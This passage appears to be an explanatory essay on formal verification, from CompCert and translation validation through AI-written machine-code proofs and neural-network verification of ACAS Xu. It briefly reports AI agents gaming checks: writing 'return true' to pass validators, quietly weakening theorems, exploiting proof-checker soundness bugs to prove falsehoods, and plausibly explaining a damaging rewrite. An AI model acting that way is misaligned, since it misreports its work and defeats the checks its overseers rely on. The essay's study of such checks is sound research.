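Both steps must also have the same inputs and outputs. If the starting states are related, this argument, called a *simulation proof*, extends step by step to a run of any length. Chaining the proofs of all the passes gives the theorem for the whole compiler.

In 2009 the development was 42,000 lines long, three quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. Leroy wrote it in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a program that helps people construct proofs and then passes every step to a small proof checker.

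### Checking each translation instead

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) points out that every change to a proved compiler means redoing part of the proof, which makes the compiler's developers reluctant to improve it. The paper proposes leaving the compiler unproved and checking the result of each run instead. An analyser receives the source and the compiled program and looks for a proof that they match. If it finds one, a very simple proof checker checks the proof. Otherwise, the analyser produces a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

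Pnueli and colleagues' example was a small program in SIGNAL, a language for control systems, that reads a number and counts down from it. The generated C code does the same in a loop with many intermediate steps, and during most of those steps its variables match nothing in the source. They picked one line of the loop and compared the two programs only at that line. For the input 3, both show 3, 2 and 1 before reading the next number.

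Leroy uses this idea inside CompCert. Suppose the second instruction above were `t2 = t1 * a`. The program would still need `a` after the first instruction, so sharing a register would make the compiled code give 49 instead of 35 for `a` = 5. Finding a good assignment of temporaries to registers is a hard search problem, but it is easy to check that no two temporaries share a register while the program needs both. So Leroy left the search to unproved code and wrote a proved checker for its result. If the check fails, compilation stops. According to CompCert's list of releases, version 2.0, released in 2013, has a new register allocator that also relies on checking the result afterwards.

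Leroy also showed that this loses nothing in rigour. Take any compiler at all and wrap it like this:

```
run the untrusted compiler on S
if it reports an error, report an error
if it produces C:
    if Validate(S, C) is true, return C
    otherwise, report an error
```

If someone has proved that Validate(S, C) is true only when C preserves the meaning of S, the compiler and validator together satisfy the same theorem as a proved compiler. The validator will reject some correct translations, because no program can decide for every S and C whether they match.

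The nuclear industry combines the two methods. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome produces software for reactor protection. Engineers draw diagrams of standard blocks joined by signal lines, and a code generator that has not been proved correct turns each diagram into C. A separate verifier then checks that the C code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. The two tools share no source code, so a fault in one is unlikely to hide a fault in the other. CompCert compiles the C code only after the verifier has accepted it.

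For AI, checking an untrusted translator's output with a trusted validator looks much more promising than proving the translator correct. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model writes correct code, and a proof about one model would not apply to its successor. A validator can stay the same while the models change. Rejection is also less of a problem than it is for a compiler, since a model can use the error message to try again.

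*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for one of the compiler's passes in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months. The developer gave advice in English when the model got stuck but wrote none of the proof. Claude made mistakes, but the proof checker rejected them.

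A model that keeps trying until something passes the validator will tend to find any gap in the check, as StrongDM's agents did when they wrote `return true`. A validator that has been proved correct has no such gap, but the statement it checks against may have one. The CertiRocq developer warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, so a person still has to read the theorem statement.

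### Hundreds of bugs, and where CompCert's were

The best evidence that the proof makes a practical difference comes from testing compilers with random programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each of which computes something and prints a checksum. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

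The difficulty was generating programs with only one correct output. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose between behaviours, and Csmith had to avoid them all or make sure they didn't affect the checksum.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, 79 of them in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. One version of GCC got this function wrong:

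```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

It returned 1, meaning that 1 is greater than 255.

CompCert had bugs too. Six of them produced wrong code without warning, and all six were in the front end, which reads C text and prepares it for the proved passes. Two more came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44432 in a 16-bit field, which is too small to hold it. The proof did not rule this out because the definition of the instruction omitted the limit, but the assembler rejected the code.

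The other compilers also had many bugs in their optimising passes. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's optimising passes, which are proved correct. After Leroy fixed the reported errors and extended the proof to part of the front end, Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code.

CompCert optimises less than GCC and LLVM, which leaves fewer places for bugs. In Leroy's small 2009 benchmark, its code was 12% slower than GCC's at the second optimisation level. But less optimisation can't fully explain CompCert's lower bug count, because Csmith also found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared with optimisation switched off.

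CompCert's test results are consistent with a proof that covers every program. Random testing alone would be weaker evidence. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that after Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many others, because Csmith's programs never exercised certain parts of those compilers.

Later experience fits the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the known bugs in CompCert and two of its variants and finds none in the proved parts. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly. One variant printed `and` instead of `nand`, which gives the opposite result. According to CompCert's release notes, version 3.17, from February 2026, again fixes errors in the front end.

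### What CompCert's users still have to trust

Monniaux and Boulmé describe a trusted base that is larger than the word "proved" suggests:

- **The definitions of C and assembly.** If CompCert's definition of C differs from what programmers expect, the compiler will faithfully preserve the wrong meaning. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, an operating system kernel with its own proof, prefers to validate GCC's output for this reason. He can't be certain that CompCert and the seL4 proofs understand C in the same way.
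- **The unproved steps at both ends.** These include parts of the front end, the printing of assembly, the assembler and the linker. By the project's own estimate, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms.
- **The tools that build CompCert.** Coq converts the proved program into the language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns that into a binary. A backdoor like Thompson's in the OCaml compiler could get into CompCert without affecting the proof.
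- **Coq.** Its developers have found about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would prove something false by accident through such a bug and not notice.
- **The surroundings.** The theorem covers whole programs that CompCert compiled. Real programs also call libraries from other compilers, and CompCert assumes that a request for memory never fails.

Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in Coq or the conversion to OCaml that led to wrong code. They remark that academics give both a lot of attention, and that ordinary systematic testing of the printing step would do more good.

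Some of these gaps are closing. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, offers a tool that checks the translation afterwards by comparing the finished binary with the assembly inside CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a bug in unproved code for copying blocks of memory that silently produced wrong code on four types of processor. Berard and Kreckel report that a variant of CompCert now does most of that copying work in a proved pass. The change also made the affected functions in a reactor protection system run 1.64 times as fast on average, but Framatome has not yet adopted it.

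In early 2026 CompCert was accepted for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time a maker of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for its choice of compiler. The credit can reduce the work of showing that properties of the source also hold for the compiled code, so a proof of translation has officially replaced some inspection. It hasn't replaced testing, and Berard and Kreckel expect reactor software to need full tests of the finished system whichever compiler is used.

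The correctness proof of CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, extends further than CompCert's. It reaches the bytes of the machine code, so no assembler or linker has to be trusted. CakeML's developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof system HOL4, which produced a compiler binary that is itself proved correct. According to CakeML's website, this bootstrapped compiler is the largest program they have verified with their tools. For some programs the proof continues into the hardware, as Myreen (2021) recounts in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*. Users still have to trust mainly HOL4, the definition of the source language and the description of the processor or circuit. That description can be wrong here too. Monniaux and Boulmé mention that CakeML had a problem with oversized numbers in instructions, much like CompCert's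 on the PowerPC.

### Does code written by AI need reading?

Some programmers argue that code written by AI needs reading no more than a compiler's output does. CompCert offers a way to test this, because its theorem makes explicit what a compiler can guarantee. For a language model that turns a request R into a program P, the matching theorem would be:

Model(R) = OK(P) ⟹ for every B, if P ⇓ B then R ⇓ B

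The last term, R ⇓ B, means that the request allows behaviour B, but nobody has defined when that is true for a request in English. Trail of Bits gives the example "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching exceptions, checking inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. Leroy needed 1,100 lines of Coq to define his version of C. Without a similar definition for the request, the theorem about the model is neither true nor false, and improving the model wouldn't change that.

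Even a request to translate code can be unclear. The engineer at Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that returns `n + 1` into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`. He objects that this changes the meaning, since Python returns a larger number where C's result is undefined. The translation is fine by the standard of Leroy's theorem, because the translator may do anything where the source is undefined. It would be wrong under CompCert's own definition of C, which fixes the result. The request didn't include a definition of C, so whether the models made a mistake depends on which one the person had in mind.

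Trail of Bits puts more weight on another difference, that a compiler gives the same output every time and a language model doesn't. This objection is weaker, because if CompCert's register allocator chose at random among assignments, the checker would still reject every bad one and the theorem would still hold. Repeatability also doesn't make a translator correct, as the faulty GCC returned 1 for `x > y` at every optimisation level. Randomness does cause problems, since nobody can confirm where a program came from by generating it again, and a second attempt may settle the open points of a request differently. People therefore have to keep the generated code, whereas they can discard a binary and rebuild it.

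The best argument for not reading AI-written code starts with how badly people read it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that language models produce code that looks right even when it is wrong, that people tend to trust automated suggestions, and that reviewers overestimate how well they understand the code. An incident at Trail of Bits supports his argument. When a tool that detects copied code crashed, Claude tried to fix it by rewriting a function that had nothing wrong with it. The engineer who had written the function found Claude's explanation plausible. He discovered the damage when he ran the tool, which no longer reported anything, and its tests failed.

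Some projects also work without review. The developer Aaron Stannard describes one in a blog post titled *Software 2.0*, like Karpathy's essay. AI agents maintain his parser, which splits shell commands into their parts, and he rarely looks at its code. An AI assistant with thousands of installations uses the parser to decide which commands it may run without asking. The task is narrow, and the parser gives a warning when a command is too complicated to analyse, much as a compiler may refuse a program. After every change, the parser is tested in under a minute on thousands of commands with known correct answers. Failures found in use are added to the tests.

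This is a good argument against relying on review alone, and for a parser like this one Stannard is probably right that his reading the code would add very little. Instead, he spends much of his time on specifications and examples, which together form a partial definition of R ⇓ B. But the examples are still only examples, and an attacker who wanted the assistant to run a harmful command would look for one unlike any of them. Stannard thinks that people should read most AI-written code, because few projects are as easy to check as this one.

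A formal specification and a checked proof make the case for trusting the code much stronger, and nobody needs to read the code to know that it meets the specification. Such a proof can still be weaker than CompCert's theorem, which uses the source code as a complete standard for what the compiled program should do. A specification that covers only the result would allow the version of `adder2` that also copies a file to a stranger's server. If people are to stop reading AI-written code, the specification has to rule out whatever a careful reader would have objected to.

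## Machine-code proofs written by Claude for 123 software libraries

CompCert's proof guarantees that a binary does what its source describes, including any mistakes in the source. Showing that the program is free of a particular kind of mistake takes a separate proof, and for decades few projects had the resources for one. The best known is the operating system kernel seL4. Its proof, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, which means about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

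In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs, which is about 900 times that of seL4's proof.

### From a random test to a theorem

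All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*. A program called a fuzzer feeds the software huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. To make this possible, programmers write small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. Suppose a library reads records, each of which starts with a byte that gives its length. In simplified form, the code under test might be:

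```
i = 0;
while (i < size) {
  n = data[i];           length of the record
  last = data[i + n];    its last byte
  i = i + n + 1;         go to the next record
}
```

A fuzzer would run this on millions of strings. The corresponding theorem covers every string x up to a size limit:

for every x, if x is shorter than 64 MB, then the program exits normally on x

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition is false). Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Software automatically turned the existing tests into formal specifications.

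The number of strings below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. A proof can cover them all without trying any, because it leaves `i`, `n` and `size` as variables. A read from `data` is safe if its index is less than `size`. The loop condition guarantees this for `data[i]`, but nothing in the program guarantees it for `data[i + n]`, so the proof can't be completed.

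Sometimes a proof is stuck only because the author has not yet found the right intermediate fact, and the remedy is to keep looking. Here the missing fact is false. If the input is a single byte with the value 5, the program tries to read `data[5]`, which lies outside the input. The remedy is to repair the program by adding a line before the second read:

```
if (i + n >= size) return;
```

Now the inequality holds whenever the program reaches the read, and the proof succeeds for all inputs at once. The size limit also keeps `i + n` from being much larger than 64 MB, so the sum always fits in a register and can't wrap around to a small number.

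The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem holds for the repaired version, and anyone running the old version still has the bug.

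### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude's theorems are about binaries for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The proofs use a formal semantics for these instructions, like the one CompCert needed for assembly, and apply its rules from the start of the program to its exit.

Proving the machine code takes the compiler out of the trusted base. If a compiler mistranslates a comparison, as GCC did with `x > y`, the proof covers the mistranslated instructions and can succeed only if they never crash. CompCert, a compiler that has itself been proved correct, offers something similar, but only for code it has compiled. A machine-code proof works with any compiler and any language. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that proofs about source code need a separate mathematical definition for each programming language, whereas all languages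 are translated into the same set of machine instructions.

The drawback is that the proofs are long. OpenNET mentions about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Even a short C program becomes a much longer binary once the linker adds library code.

The comparison with seL4 is fair as a measure of effort, but Claude's theorems establish a much weaker property. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification describes, while Claude's 239 theorems show that certain programs don't crash.

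Most PCs and servers also don't have RISC-V processors. Compiling one of the 123 libraries for an ordinary PC produces a different binary that the theorem does not cover, so the user has to trust a compiler again. A proof for the x86 processors in most PCs came eight days later. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux process on such a processor, from start to exit, including the standard C library. AI models worked on the proof with guidance from human experts. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

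Even without the compiler, the trusted base remains large. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) stresses that a safety proof is about a model of execution. Someone therefore has to check that the model matches the real machine. Keles points out that the model for these proofs includes both the processor and the way Linux treats a running program. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's model leaves out programs with several threads, libraries that load while a program runs, and hardware that misbehaves. The xz backdoor got into `sshd` through a library loaded this way. Some of these gaps can be closed. A recent proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching, covers eight processor cores running at once.

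### An untrusted author and a small checker

The 180 million lines of proof are too many for anyone to read, but a computer can check them instead. George Necula described this approach in 1997 and called it *proof-carrying code*. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe. The recipient's computer derives a formula from the binary that is true only if the program is safe, then runs a small proof checker to see whether the attached proof establishes that formula. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the formula changes, and the old proof will fail unless it also proves the altered program safe.

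The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows the rules. The validators in CompCert work the same way, with unproved code searching for an answer and proved code checking it.

It also suits language models, which are good at producing plausible attempts and less good at detecting their own mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that hallucinations do no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid one and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He also calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker, a claim that later events have made look too strong.

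One example comes from BCF, a direct descendant of Necula's idea. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after the kernel has analysed them for safety. When that analysis is too coarse to accept a program, BCF lets users supply a proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a replacement for BCF's proof checker that has been proved correct. While building it, its developers generated 64 million proofs by altering existing ones and compared how the two checkers handled them. They found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which skipped some kinds of proof step and accepted some rules that lead to false conclusions. It failed to check 7.2% of the steps in the proofs for 361 compiled programs that BCF's makers had used to evaluate it. A Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged proofs, and one with *Keel*'s checker rejected them.

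### False proofs that checkers accepted

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that even one such bug is serious because an author can prove anything from a single false statement. For example, if 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by x gives 0 = x, so every number is zero. An author who can prove 0 = 1 can also prove that a crashing program never crashes.

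Most of the recent soundness bugs were found in Lean, a widely used proof system. On 22 July 2026 its developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Three days later, someone published a computer-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker written by a different author in a different language.

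The disproof was false, and *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces it to two unrelated bugs. When Lean's checker processed certain nested definitions, it built a helper definition and dropped any parameter that the helper did not mention, so it never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter. The parts of Lean that people normally use would have caught the error, but a program can bypass them and send a definition straight to the checker. Nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and the same proof exploited both. The release notes for the repaired version credit Ramana Kumar with finding the bug and Kiran Gopinathan with reporting it.

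Openwall (2026), a site for security notices, quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." A kernel is the core proof checker. Later Lean releases support his claim. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs that OpenAI had found through testing with AI, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to write two different proofs of a falsehood.

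Independent checkers are still worth having. Lean's developers note in a presentation that when two checkers disagree, the disagreement exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. Independent checkers work especially well against honest mistakes. If a random error slips past each of two checkers once in a thousand times, and the two fail independently, it slips past both once in a million. The calculation doesn't apply to an author who searches for a weakness in each checker and combines them in one proof. Wheeler's check with a second compiler has a similar limit and gives the defender the same advantage. Anyone can run an old proof through a checker that its author had never seen, or through the original checker after a repair. The Collatz disproof, for example, passed only a version of Nanoda that was a week out of date.

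None of these Lean bugs affects Anthropic's 123 libraries, because Claude wrote those proofs for Rocq. But Rocq has had critical bugs too, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recalls soundness bugs in Isabelle, the system used for the seL4 proof. All the Lean exploits were deliberate, so they don't contradict Monniaux and Boulmé's view that accidental false proofs are very unlikely. For AI-written proofs, it matters whether the model was only trying to find a valid proof or would do anything to get the checker to accept one. Nobody can yet be sure which, so it makes sense to check these proofs with several checkers and to recheck them whenever a checker is repaired. Even so, a valid proof of the wrong statement seems a greater danger than a false proof that gets past the checkers.

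### A true proof of the wrong thing

Suppose an AI writes a compression program and proves this theorem about it:

for every file, decompress(compress(file)) = file

It sounds like a complete guarantee, since nothing is ever lost. But these two functions satisfy it:

```
compress(file)   = file
decompress(file) = file
```

They don't compress anything. The theorem is still true and the proof is valid, so every checker would be right to accept it. Someone who reads only "proved correct" wouldn't find out that the data is uncompressed until the disk filled up.

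A real compression library written in Lean has this theorem as one of its main results, for inputs of less than a gigabyte, though that library does compress. A stronger specification also requires the output to follow a published format. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to such a format. Even that requirement doesn't make a program shrink files, because the format allows uncompressed blocks.

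A proof can also be misread as covering more than it does. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports an attempt to break the Lean library with Claude's help. In 105 million runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors. The testing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A proof about the complete binary would have had to cover that code too, which is a good argument for writing proofs about machine code.

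Anthropic's no-crash theorem is also a useful but weak specification. A parser that ignored its input and returned nothing would satisfy it. So would a version of `login` that let in anyone who typed Thompson's password `codenih`, because such a backdoor doesn't crash. With these proofs, users no longer have to trust the compiler to produce code that doesn't crash, but they still have to trust it not to add a backdoor. A compiler like Thompson's could plant one in the binary, and Claude could still correctly prove that the binary never crashes.

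Definitions can be wrong too. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) observes that a theorem that a program multiplies correctly is worthless if the proof defines multiplication as something else. A proof can also cover less than people assume. In 2025 two companies announced that they would verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs of computations. After a bug turned up in the system, Gunton explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) that the work had established strong security properties of certain parts.

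For this reason Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the property that was proved. When proofs took years, he argues, experts risked their reputations if they proved something trivial, and other experts read the results closely. He roughly guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, which is more than experts can review closely.

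### Who reads the specification

It is fairly reassuring that people wrote the Anthropic project's tests long before the proofs, and that all 239 theorems state the same property. A reader who understands "exits normally on every input below 64 MB" has understood most of what there is to read. The reader still has to check what each test program does, because the theorem doesn't cover any library function that the program never calls.

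Mathematics offers an even better case. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean. But the theorem's statement is a single line that mathematicians agreed on long ago. Lean's mathematics library already contained that statement, so Anthropic could compare it with the one Claude proved.

Most software has no such statement, and AI increasingly writes the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code had a Claude model describe part of Anthropic's own software in Lean and look for errors. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the software is correct, because the proofs concern the model's description of the code and don't cover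 anything the description leaves out.

*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude on CLEVER, a benchmark of short programming problems in Lean. Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of them. CLEVER's scoring, which requires a proof that a specification is equivalent to the reference answer, accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that was itself correct. Much of the gap may come from specifications that are reasonable but different from the reference, or from equivalences that are hard to prove. Still, the specification is the one part of a proof that the checker can't judge, so "arguably valid" is weak assurance. The problems were also small and clearly described, and they came with reference answers, which a payroll system usually lacks.

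Sometimes people can test a specification instead of only reading it. In another part of the project, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal definition of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The definition could have been wrong, so the new interpreter and CPython both ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. OpenNET reports that they agreed on 99.95% of them and that the differences were known special cases. The remaining 0.05% is about 850 programs. Proofs had replaced random testing for the 239 test programs, but here random testing was used to check the definition that the proof relied on. This kind of check requires an existing program to compare against, which is not available for a program that does something new.

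So a person who knows what a new program is for should read its specification, or at least many examples of what the specification allows and forbids. This is far less work than reading the code if the specification is short, but it saves no reading if a model writes a specification as long as the program.

Proofs can justify trust in software from an untrusted AI if somebody has read the specification and the checker has held up against attack. This holds even if the AI has a secret loyalty, because the checker's result depends on the proof and not on who wrote it. A disloyal model would be limited to whatever the specification leaves open. For the same reason, an accepted proof is no evidence that its author is loyal. The 123 libraries are no evidence of Claude's aims or of how it would act when its work isn't checked. Proving anything about those would require a specification that defines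 good judgement as exactly as "exits normally".

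## Proofs about a neural network itself: the ACAS Xu aircraft controllers

Anthropic's 239 theorems are about ordinary programs. A neural network also computes a precise mathematical function, so people can try to prove theorems about the network itself. The best-known early attempt was about ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

The system, ACAS Xu, looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers tried replacing the table with neural networks. An early prototype used 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each has about 13,000 weights and 300 *ReLUs*, units that output max(0, input). A network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, the angle between the two headings, and both speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of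 conflict" (no turn needed) and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and how soon the aircraft could be at the same height.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so a network could give bad advice between two tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool that can check every input in a region at once.

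### Ten properties

The specification was a list of ten properties, each with a range for every input and a condition on the scores. Property 3 covers another aircraft that is close and coming almost straight at one's own:

```
IF    distance      1,500 to 1,800 feet
      direction     within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
      heading       almost exactly opposite to one's own
      own speed     at least 980 feet per second
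      other speed   at least 960 feet per second
THEN  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Reluplex searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. Any such input is a counterexample. If Reluplex can show that there is none, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. The results were:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Timed out | Hours |
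|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" when an aircraft approaches head-on | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4: no "clear of conflict" behind a slower aircraft | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the right advice in four other regions, one network each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
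| 7: no strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8: in a similar situation, after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Katz and colleagues proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and left five open. The computing took about ten days, excluding runs that timed out. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable because the specification itself was wrong, which it took people who knew the system to notice. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away.

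### Bounds and cases

Without ReLUs, a network would be a single linear formula and such proofs would be easy. A network with one input and two units is enough to show the difficulty:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation, *interval bounds*, bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units being 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

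Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is zero or more, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If x is negative, y = −x. Either way, y lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

Each unit whose input could have either sign may need such a split, so n units can need 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Most of these cases never come up. When the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive in the current case, the unit passes its input on unchanged and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds settled the rest. Proving property 1 for 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits in total.

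Newer tools save many splits by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, which leaves the exact upper bound without any splitting. In larger networks the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds, so the tools combine them with case splits.

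Proof time also depends on the size of the region. For one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advice stays the same if each input changes by up to 0.01, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a famously hard type of logic puzzle, into a network and a property, so that finding a suitable input for the network solves the puzzle. A method that was fast for every network would therefore be fast for every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a proof is impossible, that any particular network is hard to verify, or that the time must grow as 2ⁿ. It also doesn't prevent developers from building networks that are easy to verify.

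### What the tools can verify now

The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware explains some of the progress since 2017, and better methods explain much of the rest.

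In the competition's main track, the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Some examples:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | suitable scores throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | same label after small changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
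| two sentence classifiers | 4,000 each | same label throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| two small vision transformers | about 70,000 each | same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |

These success rates don't show how much of a typical network the tools can verify, because the people who propose the problems also select them. The vision transformer set, for example, excludes problems that a simple method could already solve.

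Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists depends on the verifier, which is a complicated program and part of the trusted base. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner. This could be a real advance or the result of a bug. The problem set can't be used to tell which, because its makers had removed nearly all problems with a known counterexample. ACT placed tenth overall and made ten errors on other problems, so its result needs an independent check.

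The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors. Its developers built it with Claude Code in two months, so an AI-written program is now one of the best tools for verifying AI. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check, as Claude did for the 123 libraries.

Rounding is a further problem, because many verifiers use exact arithmetic while computers run networks with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the limit may count as a counterexample in one program and not in another. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its makers say its results therefore lack a strict guarantee. Some backdoors appear only after compilation, so a user also needs to know that the deployed network behaves like the one in the proof.

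### Why language models are harder

Even Open-1B, the small language model with repeatable training, has 12 times as many weights as VGG-16, and the leading models are far larger. But size is only part of the difficulty, because researchers can prove much less about the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, than about VGG-16, which has slightly more weights.

One reason is that a word, unlike a picture, can't change by a tiny amount. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that texts therefore have no convenient neighbourhood to check. It adds that errors in the bounds build up across a model's *attention* layers, which determine how much each word influences the others, until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

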